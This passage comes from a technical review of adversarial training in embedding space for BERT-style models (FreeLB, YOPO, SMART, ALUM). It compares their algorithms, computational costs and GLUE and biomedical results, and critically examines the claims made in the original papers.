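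Keeping the parameters fixed until the search is over avoids the problem. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2019) did this in *You Only Propagate Once*, though for a different reason. Their method, YOPO, adds up the parameter gradients from all the passes on a minibatch and then makes one update. Many optimisers use momentum, a running average of past gradients, and they warned that letting it accumulate over several versions of the same minibatch could cause serious overfitting.

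YOPO also reduces the computation needed for the search itself. The perturbation enters the network only through the first layer, so after a full pass the algorithm freezes the derivative of the loss with respect to that layer's output. It then updates the perturbation *n* times using only the first layer, before the next full pass. YOPO-5-3 makes five full passes and 15 updates of the perturbation. Training a large CIFAR-10 network took 476 minutes with YOPO-5-3, compared with 2,713 for ten-step ascent and 667 for FreeAT with eight replays. All three networks had between 47% and 48% accuracy under attack.

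Zhu and colleagues doubted that the updates using a frozen derivative achieve much. If the first layer is linear, as in the original implementation, the frozen derivative gives the same direction every time, so *n* small updates amount to one step *n* times as long. They dropped these updates from FreeLB but kept the delayed update. This makes FreeLB very similar to YOPO with *n* = 1, which Zhang and colleagues had described as essentially FreeAT with a delayed update.

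| Method | Full passes per minibatch | Parameter updates per minibatch | Full passes per update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| K-step ascent | K + 1 | 1 | K + 1 |
| FreeAT with K replays | K | K | 1 |
| YOPO-*m*-*n* | *m*, plus *m* × *n* first-layer updates | 1 | *m* |
| FreeLB with K steps | K | 1 | K |

Some papers, including *Fast is better than free* (2020) and that of Zhu and colleagues, give the number of passes for K-step ascent as K rather than K + 1. Using the K + 1 count, three-step ascent takes four passes and three-step FreeLB takes three, which is still about three times the computation of ordinary fine-tuning. The "free" in FreeLB's name refers to the parameter gradients, which add almost nothing to the computation needed for the search.

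### FreeLB line by line

FreeLB stands for "Free Large-Batch". For each minibatch, the algorithm proceeds as follows:

1. Draw every entry of the starting perturbation δ₀ uniformly between −ε and ε, and divide it by √N, where N is the number of entries. Set the accumulated gradient *g* to zero.
2. Run the perturbed embeddings through the model, and compute the gradients for the parameters and the perturbation in one backward pass.
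3. Add 1/K of the parameter gradient to *g*, but leave the parameters unchanged.
4. Move the perturbation a distance α along its normalised gradient, and project it back inside the radius if necessary.
5. After K rounds of steps 2 to 4, update the parameters once by subtracting *g* times the learning rate.

Dividing by √N keeps the starting point inside the radius, at a typical length of ε/√3, or about 0.58ε. Without the division, a typical start for a sentence of 20 word pieces in the smaller BERT would be about 72 times the radius.

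In the toy example, FreeLB starts from a zero perturbation and runs for three rounds with a step size of 0.1. It computes parameter gradients at logits of 2.0, 1.5 and 1.0, where the losses are 0.127, 0.201 and 0.313, and the update reduces the average loss, 0.214. Standard ascent trains only on the last of these points. FreeLB never trains on the perturbation from its final ascent step, so that step could be left out.

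The real algorithm starts from random noise instead of zero, but this noise barely changes the loss, so the first of the K losses should be close to the clean loss. Zhu and colleagues used K = 2 on four of the eight GLUE tasks for which they list settings, and K = 3 on the other four. Sentences with only random noise added therefore contributed half of each update on the first four tasks and a third on the others.

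The comparison with a large batch follows from the formula for the accumulated gradient:

$$g=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{t=0}^{K-1}\frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{(X,y)\in B}\nabla_\theta L\big(f_\theta(X+\delta_t),y\big)$$

Here |B| is the number of examples in the minibatch, and each example has its own δ_t. Since the parameters θ are the same in every term, the double sum is an ordinary average over K|B| perturbed examples. With 32 sentences and K = 3, the update is the same as in ordinary training on a batch of the 96 perturbed sentences. FreeAT does not have this property because it updates the parameters between passes.

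The larger batch, however, holds three versions of the same 32 sentences, so it reduces the noise from random sampling less than 96 different sentences would. The algorithm must also create the versions one after another, because each depends on the gradient at the previous one.

### One dropout mask for the whole search

Fine-tuning RoBERTa normally involves dropout, which sets a random pattern of values, called the mask, to zero on each pass. With a new mask on every pass, each ascent step attacks a slightly different network.

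The toy classifier gives an extreme example. Suppose the first mask removes the second entry of the embedding. The gradient then points along the first entry alone, and a step of 0.1 gives the perturbation (−0.1, 0). If the next mask removes the first entry instead, this perturbation has no effect.

Zhu and colleagues therefore kept the same mask for all K passes on a minibatch and drew a new one for the next minibatch. They tested this choice on RTE and two other GLUE tasks, CoLA and MRPC. In CoLA, the model judges whether a sentence is grammatical, and the score is a correlation multiplied by 100. In MRPC, it judges whether two sentences have the same meaning. The table gives the median of five runs on the development sets, which are held-out examples with public labels.

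| Task | Ordinary fine-tuning | FreeLB, new mask each pass | FreeLB, same mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTE | 85.61 | 87.14 | 88.13 |
| CoLA | 67.57 | 69.31 | 71.12 |
| MRPC | 90.69 | 90.93 | 91.42 |

On CoLA, the fixed mask accounts for about half of FreeLB's total gain, a difference larger than the standard deviation of about one point across runs. The differences on the other two tasks are smaller than that variation, but they are in the same direction, and keeping the mask takes no extra computation.

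*Fast AdvProp* (2022) reports a related problem with images. Training became unstable when the method reused gradients from the search, and the paper suggests this happened because the network normalised its internal values differently during the search than during training.

### Results on GLUE

The main results are test-set scores from GLUE's evaluation server. The smaller BERT's score rose from 78.3 to 79.4 with a single model for each task. CoLA improved from 52.1 to 54.5. Performance fell only on MRPC, where the F1 score (which balances missed matches against false ones) dropped from 88.9 to 88.1. The baseline was BERT's published result, so the comparison does not show how much either score would vary between runs.

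The overall score for RoBERTa-large rose from 88.5 to 88.8. For this result, Zhu and colleagues submitted an ensemble of seven models for each task. For RTE, MRPC and the sentence-similarity task STS-B, they started from models already fine-tuned on MNLI, the largest GLUE task. The 0.3-point gain is small and does not measure what FreeLB would add to a single model.

The development-set results are more informative about single models, because Zhu and colleagues ran each configuration five times with different random seeds and reported the median. FreeLB had the highest median on all eight tasks. Besides the gains on RTE, CoLA and MRPC, it raised the score on STS-B from 92.20 to 92.67 and on film-review sentiment from 96.56 to 96.79. For the three largest tasks, the researchers compared FreeLB with RoBERTa's published scores instead of repeating the ordinary fine-tuning, and the gains were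 0.3 to 0.4 points.

FreeLB also scored above standard ascent and FreeAT throughout, although its lead was small on QQP, a task of matching duplicate questions (92.60 against 92.49 and 92.48). Zhu and colleagues wrote their own versions of the competing methods, released them with their code, and used the same step size and number of steps for all three methods. If they chose those settings to suit FreeLB, the comparison favours it.

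One of the five runs of standard ascent on STS-B and one of the five runs of FreeAT on RTE failed to converge, and Zhu and colleagues noted that even ordinary fine-tuning could be very unstable. One failed run has little effect on a median, so a median describes a typical success well but doesn't show how often a method fails.

The gains were also much larger on the development sets than on the test sets. CoLA rose by 3.55 points on the development set but only 0.2 points on the test set, from 67.8 to 68.0, while RTE rose by 2.5 points on the development set and 0.5 on the test set. Ensembles and different starting models may explain part of this. Another likely reason is that researchers usually tune the radius, step size and number of steps on the development set, which raises scores there more than on new data.

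The comparison with YOPO has similar limits. Zhu and colleagues treated everything up to the end of RoBERTa's first encoder layer as YOPO's first layer, so that the first-layer updates would not amount to one longer step. They kept FreeLB's other settings and divided the step size by *n*. With three full passes and two first-layer updates after each, YOPO scored 87.05 on RTE, 70.40 on CoLA and 90.44 on MRPC, below FreeLB on all three. On five other tasks, with the original step size, the gap was smaller. On MNLI, for example, FreeLB scored 90.61 and YOPO 90.59. Zhu and colleagues left a full search over settings for both methods to future work. The results give no reason to add the first-layer updates, but they don't establish that FreeLB is better than a well-tuned YOPO.

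FreeLB also helped with other models and tasks. On all eight GLUE tasks, it raised the median score of ALBERT, another successor to BERT, by 0.1 to 1.7 points over published results. It raised RoBERTa's accuracy on a set of difficult school science questions from 64.44% to 65.36%. On CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday reasoning, accuracy rose by 1.25 points on the development set, but the test score of 72.2% was only 0.1 points above the published result for RoBERTa.

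### Measuring robustness around each sentence

Zhu and colleagues also measured embedding robustness, which is how little the loss rises under the worst perturbation within a given radius. They searched for that perturbation with 2,000 steps of ascent, far more than they used in training. They used only examples that all the models classified correctly, which left 227 for RTE, 850 for CoLA and 355 for MRPC.

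They set a separate radius for each example, small enough that one reference model still classified it correctly after the search. This favours the reference model, so they ran the test twice, first with the FreeLB model as the reference and then with the standard-ascent model. The pattern was the same both times. The table shows the results with FreeLB as the reference. Losses are in units of 0.0001.

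| Task | Training | Median rise in loss | Median clean loss | Development score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTE | Ordinary | 5.1 | 4.5 | 86.69 |
| RTE | Standard ascent | 4.7 | 6.2 | 87.41 |
| RTE | FreeLB | 3.0 | 4.1 | 89.21 |
| CoLA | Ordinary | 6.1 | 5.2 | 69.91 |
| CoLA | Standard ascent | 128.2 | 436.1 | 70.84 |
| CoLA | FreeLB | 1.4 | 7.2 | 71.40 |
| MRPC | Ordinary | 102 | 19 | 91.67 |
| MRPC | Standard ascent | 57 | 54 | 91.17 |
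| MRPC | FreeLB | 36 | 27 | 91.17 |

FreeLB had the smallest rise on every task. On CoLA, standard ascent led to a rise 21 times that of ordinary training, making the model far less robust by this measure.

Much of that figure may reflect lower confidence. The standard-ascent model's clean loss on CoLA corresponds to a probability of about 96% for the correct label, compared with 99.95% for the ordinary model. When a model is less certain, the same change in its logits produces a much larger change in its loss. Relative to the clean loss, the rise on CoLA was about 117% for ordinary training, 29% for standard ascent and 19% for FreeLB. These ratios are rough, because the two medians may come from different examples. By this measure, both adversarial methods appear to have made the model more stable on all three tasks, but FreeLB does not appear consistently better than standard ascent, which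 had the smaller rise on MRPC (106% against 133%).

The medians also do not reflect a few very fragile examples. For the ordinary model on RTE, the standard deviation of the rise was about 1.5, roughly 3,000 times the median.

Zhu and colleagues say this kind of robustness is positively correlated with generalisation. The RTE results fit that description, since the three models rank in the same order on both measures. On MRPC, however, the FreeLB model was more robust than the ordinary one but scored half a point lower. On CoLA, the standard-ascent model had by far the largest rise in loss and still scored higher than the ordinary model. Three models on three tasks are too few to settle the question, but they show that a more robust model is not always more accurate.

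### The argument from several radii

Zhu and colleagues offered a theoretical reason why FreeLB should generalise better than standard ascent. They describe its objective as an average of K worst cases:

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{(X,y)}\left[\frac{1}{K}\sum_{t=0}^{K-1}\max_{\delta_t\in\mathcal{I}_t}L\big(f_\theta(X+\delta_t),y\big)\right]$$

The region 𝓘_t contains the points within αt of the random start and within ε of the original embeddings. This region grows with each step, so "FreeLB: Enhanced Adversarial Training for Natural Language Understanding" argues that FreeLB makes the model stable under up to K different limits on the perturbation, whereas standard ascent does so under only one.

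They support this with a theorem from Sokolić, Giryes and colleagues (2016), in *Generalization Error of Invariant Classifiers*. Generalisation error here means the gap between a classifier's loss on its training examples and its expected loss on new ones. The theorem's upper bound on this gap depends on how many small balls are needed to cover all possible inputs. If a classifier always gives the same output for an input and its T transformed versions, the balls need to cover only one version. This can reduce the number of balls by a factor of T, and the bound by a factor of √T.

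Sokolić and colleagues tested the idea on handwritten digits in two, four or eight rotations. A network built to ignore rotation had a smaller gap than a conventional one, and the ratio of the two gaps roughly followed √T.

The theorem fits FreeLB much less well. It requires the transformed versions of an input to be farther apart than the diameter of a covering ball, because versions in the same ball are not counted separately. Otherwise, according to Sokolić and colleagues, an invariant classifier has no advantage. A rotated digit is usually far from the original in pixel space, but FreeLB's perturbations are small by design. On RTE the step size was 0.03, so successive versions of a sentence are at most 0.03 apart. The ball's diameter equals the classifier's margin, which is roughly how decisively it separates the correct label from the others. The condition could therefore hold only if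 the margin were below 0.03, with the classifier scaled so that its output changes no faster than its input.

The theorem also assumes a fixed set of transformations and exact invariance to all of them, but FreeLB computes new perturbations for every example at every update and only lowers the loss at those points. Even if all the conditions held, K = 2 or 3 would improve the bound by a factor of at most 1.7, and a smaller upper bound does not guarantee a smaller gap. If stability at more radii were the main benefit, we would also expect larger K to do better, yet Zhu and colleagues list K = 2 as the best setting for half of the tasks.

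A direct test would compare FreeLB with a version that averages over K perturbations of the same length, so that only the variety of radii differs. Zhu and colleagues did not report this comparison. Their results are equally consistent with the simpler explanation that the nearly clean first pass keeps the model accurate and confident on ordinary text. On CoLA, standard ascent raised the median clean loss to 0.0436, while FreeLB kept it at 0.0007. *Toward Adversarial Training on Contextualized Language Representation* notes a broader doubt about whether these models improve because of the adversarial examples themselves.

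## Penalising changed predictions in fine-tuning and pre-training

FreeLB perturbs a text to raise the loss on its correct label, then trains the model on the perturbed text. Two other methods penalise the change a perturbation causes in the model's own prediction. The virtual adversarial loss of Miyato, Dai and Goodfellow had already done this for LSTMs. *SMART* (Jiang, He and colleagues, 2019) added such a penalty to fine-tuning. Liu and colleagues, some of whom had worked on SMART, applied it to pre-training with an algorithm called ALUM.

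### SMART's penalty

Jiang and colleagues wanted to reduce overfitting, which is a particular risk when a model with hundreds of millions of parameters learns from only a few thousand labelled examples. Their objective adds a penalty to the ordinary loss:

$$\min_\theta\;\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[\ell\big(f(X_i;\theta),y_i\big)+\lambda_s\max_{\|\delta_i\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\ell_s\big(f(X_i+\delta_i;\theta),\,f(X_i;\theta)\big)\Big]$$

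Here ℓ is the task's ordinary loss, ℓ_s measures the gap between the perturbed and clean predictions, and λ_s is the weight of the penalty. Jiang and colleagues used weights of 1, 3 or 5, and saw only slight differences in performance between 1 and 10. The correct label appears only in the ordinary loss, which the model computes on clean text.

For classification, the gap is the KL divergence in both directions added together:

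$$\ell_s(P,Q)=\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q)+\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P)$$

In the toy classifier of the earlier sections, the worst perturbation lowers the probability of "positive" from 0.88 to 0.73. The divergence is 0.067 in one direction and 0.083 in the other, which add up to a penalty of 0.150. The opposite perturbation raises the probability to 0.95, for a penalty of 0.072. The symmetrised penalty is therefore about twice as large for the harmful perturbation as for the milder one, compared with 1.6 times for the one-way divergence.

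Miyato, Dai and Goodfellow held the clean prediction fixed as a target. SMART's objective treats the clean and perturbed predictions alike, so training can also reduce the difference between them by making the clean prediction less confident. The ordinary loss counteracts this whenever the model's prediction is correct.

In a regression task such as STS-B, the model outputs a single similarity score, so KL divergence does not apply. The penalty is instead the squared difference between the scores with and without the perturbation. For example, if a perturbation moves the score from 3.2 to 3.0, the penalty is 0.04.

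### Keeping each update near the last model

The other part of SMART limits how far the model's predictions move in one update. Jiang and colleagues took the idea from proximal point methods, which solve an optimisation problem in rounds and penalise the distance from the previous round's solution:

$$\theta_{t+1}=\arg\min_\theta\;F(\theta)+\mu\,\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell_s\big(f(X_i;\theta),\,f(X_i;\theta_t)\big)$$

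F is the objective above, including the adversarial penalty, and μ, which Jiang and colleagues set to 1, is the weight of the proximal term. This term is meant to stop fine-tuning from quickly erasing what the model learned in pre-training.

The proximal term measures distance by the change in predictions rather than in parameters. The toy classifier has weights (3, 4), and the embedding (0.4, 0.2) gives it a logit of 2.0. Adding (0.1, −0.2) to the weights leaves the logit at 2.0, so the proximal term is zero. Adding (0.2, 0.1) instead raises the logit to 2.1, so the term is positive, even though both changes have the same length.

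Solving this problem fully at every round would take too much computation, so Jiang and colleagues take a single optimiser step. In the plain version of the method, the model and its reference are identical at the start of a round, so the proximal term is at its minimum and its gradient is zero. Apart from any random differences due to dropout, the term would have no effect on a single step.

The version they used compares the model with a moving average of its past parameters instead:

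$$\tilde\theta_t=(1-\beta)\,\theta_t+\beta\,\tilde\theta_{t-1}$$

This technique was already known in semi-supervised learning as "Mean Teacher". Jiang and colleagues present it as a way to speed up optimisation, but it also keeps the reference different from the current model, which gives the proximal term a gradient. They set β to 0.99 for the first tenth of the updates and 0.999 for the rest, so the average covers roughly the last 100 updates at first and the last 1,000 later.

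On a small task, 1,000 updates is longer than the whole of fine-tuning. RTE has 2,500 training examples, so six rounds through the data in batches of 32 give about 470 updates. By the end, the starting parameters still make up about 40% of the average. On MNLI, the same six rounds give about 74,000 updates, and the starting parameters' share of the average becomes negligible long before the end. The proximal term should therefore hold the model near its starting point on RTE but only smooth recent changes on MNLI.

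### The algorithm step by step

SMART begins with the averaged model equal to the pre-trained one. For each minibatch, it then proceeds as follows:

1. Add a little Gaussian noise to the embeddings of each text.
2. Run the clean and noisy texts through the model, and compute the gap ℓ_s between the predictions.
3. Backpropagate to find the gradient of the gap with respect to the noisy embeddings, and divide it by its largest absolute entry.
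4. Take a step along this gradient, then clip every entry of the perturbation to between −ε and ε.
5. Run the perturbed text through the model and the clean text through the averaged model. Add up the ordinary loss, the weighted penalty and the weighted proximal term, and update the parameters once.
6. Move the averaged model slightly towards the new parameters.

The noise in step 1 makes the gradient of the gap non-zero, as in virtual adversarial training. Steps 2 to 4 can be repeated, but Jiang and colleagues ran them once because repeating them helped only slightly.

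They counted three more forward and three more backward passes than in ordinary fine-tuning. In practice, training took about three times as long and used about twice as much GPU memory. Three-step FreeLB takes roughly as long to train. In *Better Fine-Tuning by Reducing Representational Collapse*, however, Aghajanyan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2020) counted only two passes of each kind for SMART, using a version of its objective without the proximal term.

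### Which part raises the scores

Jiang and colleagues tested SMART on the smaller BERT, removing each part in turn. The table gives development-set scores for five GLUE tasks. In QNLI, the model decides whether a sentence contains the answer to a question. The MRPC scores are labelled as accuracy in the original table, but they match the F1 scores elsewhere in the paper.

| Task | Ordinary fine-tuning | Full SMART | Proximal term only | Adversarial penalty only |
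|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 84.5 | 85.6 | 84.8 | 85.4 |
| QNLI | 91.1 | 91.7 | 91.3 | 91.6 |
| Film-review sentiment | 92.9 | 93.0 | 92.8 | 92.9 |
| MRPC | 89.0 | 91.3 | 90.8 | 91.2 |
| RTE | 63.5 | 71.2 | 70.8 | 71.2 |

Most of the 1.1-point gain on MNLI comes from the adversarial penalty. Removing it reduces the gain by 0.8 points, while removing the proximal term reduces it by only 0.2. QNLI has the same pattern on a smaller scale.

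SMART's largest gain was 7.7 points on RTE, but 7.3 of those points remain without the adversarial penalty, the part of the method that uses perturbations. The penalty alone also produces the full gain, so either part is enough. The 0.4-point difference is about one example, since the development set has only 276. On MRPC, 1.8 of the 2.3 points remain without the penalty.

Jiang and colleagues concluded that the two parts complement each other and that all three versions beat ordinary fine-tuning. But on film reviews, the proximal term alone scored 0.1 points below ordinary fine-tuning, again a difference of about one example.

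These two very different terms have nearly the same effect on RTE, perhaps because both make the model less free to fit the training labels, and almost any such restraint may help on a small dataset. If each forward pass draws a new dropout mask, both terms also penalise disagreement between predictions made with different masks, whatever the perturbation does.

A simpler possibility is that the baseline was weak. *BERT Learns to Teach*, a paper about training small models to imitate larger ones, also reports development scores for the smaller BERT after ordinary fine-tuning. *BERT Learns to Teach* (2021) gives a much higher figure for RTE, and its other scores are also close to SMART's on most tasks:

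| Task | Training examples | Baseline in the SMART paper | SMART | Baseline in the later paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTE | 2,500 | 63.5 | 71.2 | 71.4 |
| MRPC (F1) | 3,700 | 89.0 | 91.3 | 91.6 |
| STS-B | 7,000 | 89.2 | 90.0 | 90.2 |
| CoLA | 8,500 | 54.7 | 59.1 | 58.9 |
| Film-review sentiment | 67,000 | 92.9 | 93.0 | 93.0 |
| QNLI | 108,000 | 91.1 | 91.7 | 91.2 |
| QQP (accuracy) | 364,000 | 90.9 | 91.5 | 91.4 |
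| MNLI | 393,000 | 84.5 | 85.6 | 84.6 |

SMART beats the later baseline by more than 0.2 points only on QNLI and MNLI. The comparison is rough, since the two papers used different code and may have selected their runs differently, but it weakens Jiang and colleagues' claim that SMART helps most on small datasets. The gain on MNLI looks more reliable, because the two baselines match on that task and most of the gain in the ablation comes from the adversarial penalty.

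Another of their experiments varied the amount of training data. They started from MT-DNN, a version of BERT trained on several GLUE tasks at once, and fine-tuned it on between 0.1% and 100% of SNLI, a large dataset for judging whether one sentence follows from another. With 549 examples, BERT alone scored 52.5%, MT-DNN 82.1% and MT-DNN with SMART 82.7%. With all 549,367 examples, the scores were 91.0%, 91.5% and 91.6%. SMART's contribution was somewhat larger when data was scarce, but it never exceeded 0.8 points. Training on related tasks helped far more, and also raised the RTE score to 79.1 without an adversarial penalty.

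Jiang and colleagues also examined MNLI examples on which five human annotators had disagreed about the label. SMART improved RoBERTa's accuracy at every level of agreement, and by more on the more ambiguous examples. The penalty plausibly helps here because it does not use the label, and a single label poorly summarises an example that people read differently. However, *BERTer* (2024), a small independent project, applied SMART's adversarial penalty to three tasks, and accuracy improved only on paraphrase detection.

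### Comparisons with FreeLB and T5

With RoBERTa-large, Jiang and colleagues compared SMART's development scores with those that Zhu and colleagues had published for FreeLB.

| Task | RoBERTa | FreeLB | SMART |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 90.2 | 90.6 | 91.1 |
| QNLI | 94.7 | 95.0 | 95.6 |
| QQP | 92.2 | 92.6 | 92.4 |
| RTE | 86.6 | 88.1 | 92.0 |
| Film-review sentiment | 96.4 | 96.7 | 96.9 |
| MRPC | 90.9 | 91.4 | 89.2 (accuracy), 92.1 (F1) |
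| CoLA | 68.0 | 71.1 | 70.6 |
| STS-B | 92.4 | 92.7 | 92.8 |

Jiang and colleagues counted MRPC among SMART's six wins on eight tasks, comparing its F1 score of 92.1 with a FreeLB score of 91.4. But Zhu and colleagues had labelled the 91.4 as accuracy, and SMART's accuracy was 89.2. If that label is correct, FreeLB did better on MRPC and SMART won on five tasks.

Most of the remaining differences are half a point or less, but SMART led by 3.9 points on RTE. FreeLB's score is the median of five runs with a standard deviation of 1.2, so a lucky run alone is unlikely to explain a gap of more than three standard deviations. Yet the advantage did not carry over to the test set, where a single SMART model scored 87.9, while ensembles scored 88.2 with ordinary fine-tuning and 88.7 with FreeLB. Ensembling gives those two scores an advantage, but SMART's drop from 92.0 on the development set to 87.9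 on the test set suggests that the development score overstated its performance.

The paper's best-known claim is that SMART outperformed T5, a Google model with 11 billion parameters, about 30 times as many as RoBERTa-large. On the GLUE leaderboard of 5 December 2019, MT-DNN-SMART scored 89.9 and T5 scored 89.7. The MT-DNN-SMART entry combined SMART with multi-task training and data augmentation, and it mixed results from ensembles and single models. A single RoBERTa model with SMART scored 88.4, below both T5 and the FreeLB ensemble, which scored 88.8.

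The single SMART model matched or exceeded every other entry on film-review sentiment, MRPC and STS-B, which is impressive for its size, but T5 was far ahead on CoLA (70.8 against 65.1) and RTE (92.5 against 87.9). MT-DNN-SMART's overall lead was also small, and it does not hold against the T5 paper, *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* (2019), which reports an average of 90.3 for the largest T5 model.

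### Moving the penalty into pre-training

SMART has to be run again for every task. Liu and colleagues instead applied the penalty while the model was learning to predict hidden words, so that any later task could benefit from it. ALUM's objective has the same form as SMART's, without the proximal term:

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{(X,y)}\Big[\ell\big(f(X;\theta),y\big)+\alpha\max_{\delta}\,\ell\big(f(X+\delta;\theta),\,f(X;\theta)\big)\Big]$$

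In pre-training, y is the hidden word and f gives a probability for every word piece in the vocabulary. The correct answer is often uncertain. Suppose the text was "The film was dull" and the algorithm has hidden "dull". The model might give 0.4 to "dull", 0.3 to "boring" and 0.3 to everything else. This is sensible, because "The film was boring" is also a good sentence.

Adversarial training based on the label would find the perturbation that most lowers the probability of "dull", then train the model to raise it again, partly by lowering the probability of "boring". This pushes the model further towards one of several acceptable answers. The virtual adversarial loss is zero as long as the perturbation leaves the probabilities at 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. The ordinary loss still rewards "dull" in this sentence, but rewards "boring" in others, so over many sentences the model learns how often each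 word fits.

Liu and colleagues reported that the virtual loss worked better than the label-based one, especially with noisy labels. As evidence, they said pre-training benefited from a larger weight on the penalty, α, which they set to 10 in pre-training and 1 in fine-tuning. This benefit suggests that the penalty is useful, but it is not a direct comparison of the two losses, and they gave no scores for a label-based version.

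They replaced the proximal term with a curriculum, in which the model first trains on the ordinary loss alone and the penalty is added later. For BERT, they used 500,000 ordinary steps followed by 500,000 adversarial ones. This order makes sense because the penalty uses the model's own predictions as targets. Early in pre-training those predictions are close to random, so making them stable would have little value.

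According to Liu and colleagues, the curriculum made the proximal term largely unnecessary. They did not publish an ablation to test this, but removing the term from SMART lowered scores by at most 0.2 points, which suggests that little was lost. Omitting the term also saves the forward pass through the averaged model and the memory needed to store that model.

### The cost of an adversarial step

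Ordinary training takes one forward and one backward pass, while Liu and colleagues count three forward and two backward passes for ALUM. The forward passes process the clean text, the text with random noise, and the text with the final perturbation. One backward pass finds the perturbation, and the other updates the parameters. The update pass covers both the clean and the perturbed text, so counting each text separately gives three backward passes for the same kind of loss.

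A backward pass takes about as much computation as two forward passes, the ratio Aghajanyan and colleagues use. At that ratio, an ordinary step takes the equivalent of three forward passes and an ALUM step takes seven, or about 2.3 times as much.

The paper describes an adversarial step as taking "approximately 1.5 times longer" than a standard one, which could mean either 1.5 or 2.5 times as long. The length of the control run gives a better estimate. Liu and colleagues trained an ordinary BERT for 1.6 million steps, which they say took roughly as long as ALUM's 500,000 ordinary and 500,000 adversarial steps. Each adversarial step must have taken about as long as 2.2 ordinary ones, close to the estimate from counting passes. The matching control would have needed 1.25 million steps if an adversarial step took 1.5 times as long, and 1.75 million if it took 2.5 times as long.

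The control is therefore fair under most interpretations. It had far more training time than ALUM if an adversarial step took 1.5 times as long as a standard one, and fell short by less than a tenth if it took 2.5 times as long.

### Comparing ALUM with longer ordinary training

Liu and colleagues pre-trained three versions of the smaller BERT on English Wikipedia, then fine-tuned each without adversarial training. They tested the models on MNLI and on SQuAD, in which the model finds the answer to a question in a Wikipedia passage. Version 2.0 of SQuAD adds questions that the passage does not answer. SQuAD is scored by F1, here the overlap between the model's answer and the correct one. MNLI has two test sets, one drawn from the same sources as the training data and one from different sources.

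| Test | BERT, 1 million steps | BERT, 1.6 million steps | ALUM, 1 million steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD v1.1 | 88.5 | 89.6 | 90.8 |
| SQuAD v2.0 | 76.5 | 77.8 | 80.2 |
| MNLI, same sources | 84.5 | 85.0 | 85.8 |
| MNLI, different sources | 84.4 | 84.8 | 86.1 |

ALUM scores 2.3 points higher on SQuAD v1.1 than the model without extra training. The longer-trained control shows that extra training time alone accounts for 1.1 of those points, leaving 1.2 for the adversarial penalty. On the other three tests, longer training accounts for between a quarter and two-fifths of the gain. ALUM still beats the control on all four tests, so this is better evidence for the penalty than most of the GLUE comparisons, in which the adversarial methods used several times as much computation as their baselines. However, only one model was pre-trained in each condition, so the variation between pre-training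 runs is unknown.

The timing of the improvement also suggests that the penalty caused it. Liu and colleagues tracked MNLI scores through pre-training. ALUM began to outscore BERT after the adversarial phase started at 500,000 steps, and the gap was still widening at the end.

They then tested whether ALUM could improve a model that had already had extensive pre-training. They continued RoBERTa's pre-training for 100,000 steps on 82 gigabytes of text, with and without the penalty. RoBERTa-large's score on MNLI rose from 90.2 to 90.3 with ordinary continued training and to 90.9 with ALUM. On film-review sentiment, the original model scored 96.4, compared with 96.3 after ordinary continued training and 96.6 with ALUM.

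This control matches the number of steps but not the training time, since an ALUM step takes about twice as long. More ordinary training might have closed some of the gap, but that seems unlikely because the first 100,000 steps made almost no difference. New text cannot explain ALUM's gain either, because the 82 gigabytes were a subset of RoBERTa's original pre-training data.

SMART can be added when fine-tuning a model that ALUM has pre-trained. On the SNLI test set, this raised accuracy from 93.0% to 93.4%, and on SciTail, a similar task based on science questions, from 96.3% to 96.8%. The gains are small, but they suggest that adversarial pre-training does not make adversarial fine-tuning redundant. (Liu and colleagues also reported gains on ANLI, Adversarial SQuAD and HellaSwag, three datasets designed to be difficult for language models.)

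### Tasks and domains with no gain

The full GLUE results are less uniform. The table gives development scores for RoBERTa before and after continued pre-training with ALUM.

| Task | RoBERTa-base | With ALUM | RoBERTa-large | With ALUM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 87.6 | 88.1 | 90.2 | 90.9 |
| Film-review sentiment | 94.8 | 95.3 | 96.4 | 96.6 |
| QNLI | 92.8 | 93.1 | 94.7 | 95.1 |
| CoLA | 63.6 | 63.6 | 67.8 | 68.2 |
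| RTE | 78.7 | 80.2 | 86.6 | 87.3 |
| MRPC | 90.2 | 90.9 | 90.9 | 91.1 |
| QQP | 91.9 | 92.0 | 92.2 | 92.2 |
| STS-B | 91.2 | 91.1 | 92.4 | 92.1 |

ALUM did not change the score on CoLA for the base model or on QQP for the large one, and STS-B scores fell slightly for both. The average gain over the eight tasks is 0.4 points for the base model and 0.3 for the large one. The ALUM scores are averages of five fine-tuning runs, while the RoBERTa scores come from its original paper, so differences of a few tenths of a point may have causes other than ALUM. A further control, ordinary continued training, is available only for the large model on MNLI and film-review sentiment.

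The results on CoLA contrast with those of FreeLB, which raised RoBERTa-large's score on the same development set by 3.55 points. Perturbing embeddings seems to help on this task only during fine-tuning, when the model is learning to judge grammar.

The clearest negative result comes from medical text. In *Domain-Specific Language Model Pretraining for Biomedical Natural Language Processing* (2020), Gu, Tinn and colleagues, several of whom also co-wrote the ALUM paper, pre-trained a BERT model from scratch on abstracts from PubMed, a database of biomedical research. When they repeated the pre-training with an adversarial loss, the average score on their benchmark of biomedical tasks fell from 81.16 to 80.77, with declines on nine of the 13 datasets.

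The fall in the average comes entirely from two question-answering datasets with small test sets. BioASQ, with 140 test questions, fell from 87.56 to 82.71, and PubMedQA, with 500, fell from 55.84 to 53.30. A sentence-similarity dataset with only 20 test pairs rose from 92.30 to 94.11. Scores on the other ten datasets rose on some and fell on others, nearly always by less than half a point. Adversarial pre-training probably made little difference here, rather than doing harm.

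That is still surprising, because Liu and colleagues had found consistent gains on biomedical text. Both groups tested their models on the same three datasets, where the model has to find the names of genes, diseases and other biomedical terms. Liu and colleagues pre-trained on Wikipedia, and Gu and colleagues on PubMed.

| Dataset | Wikipedia BERT | With adversarial pre-training | PubMed BERT | With adversarial pre-training |
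|---|---|---|---|---|
| BC2GM | 79.7 | 81.1 | 84.52 | 84.07 |
| NCBI | 84.6 | 86.9 | 87.82 | 87.99 |
| JNLPBA | 75.7 | 76.5 | 79.10 | 79.18 |

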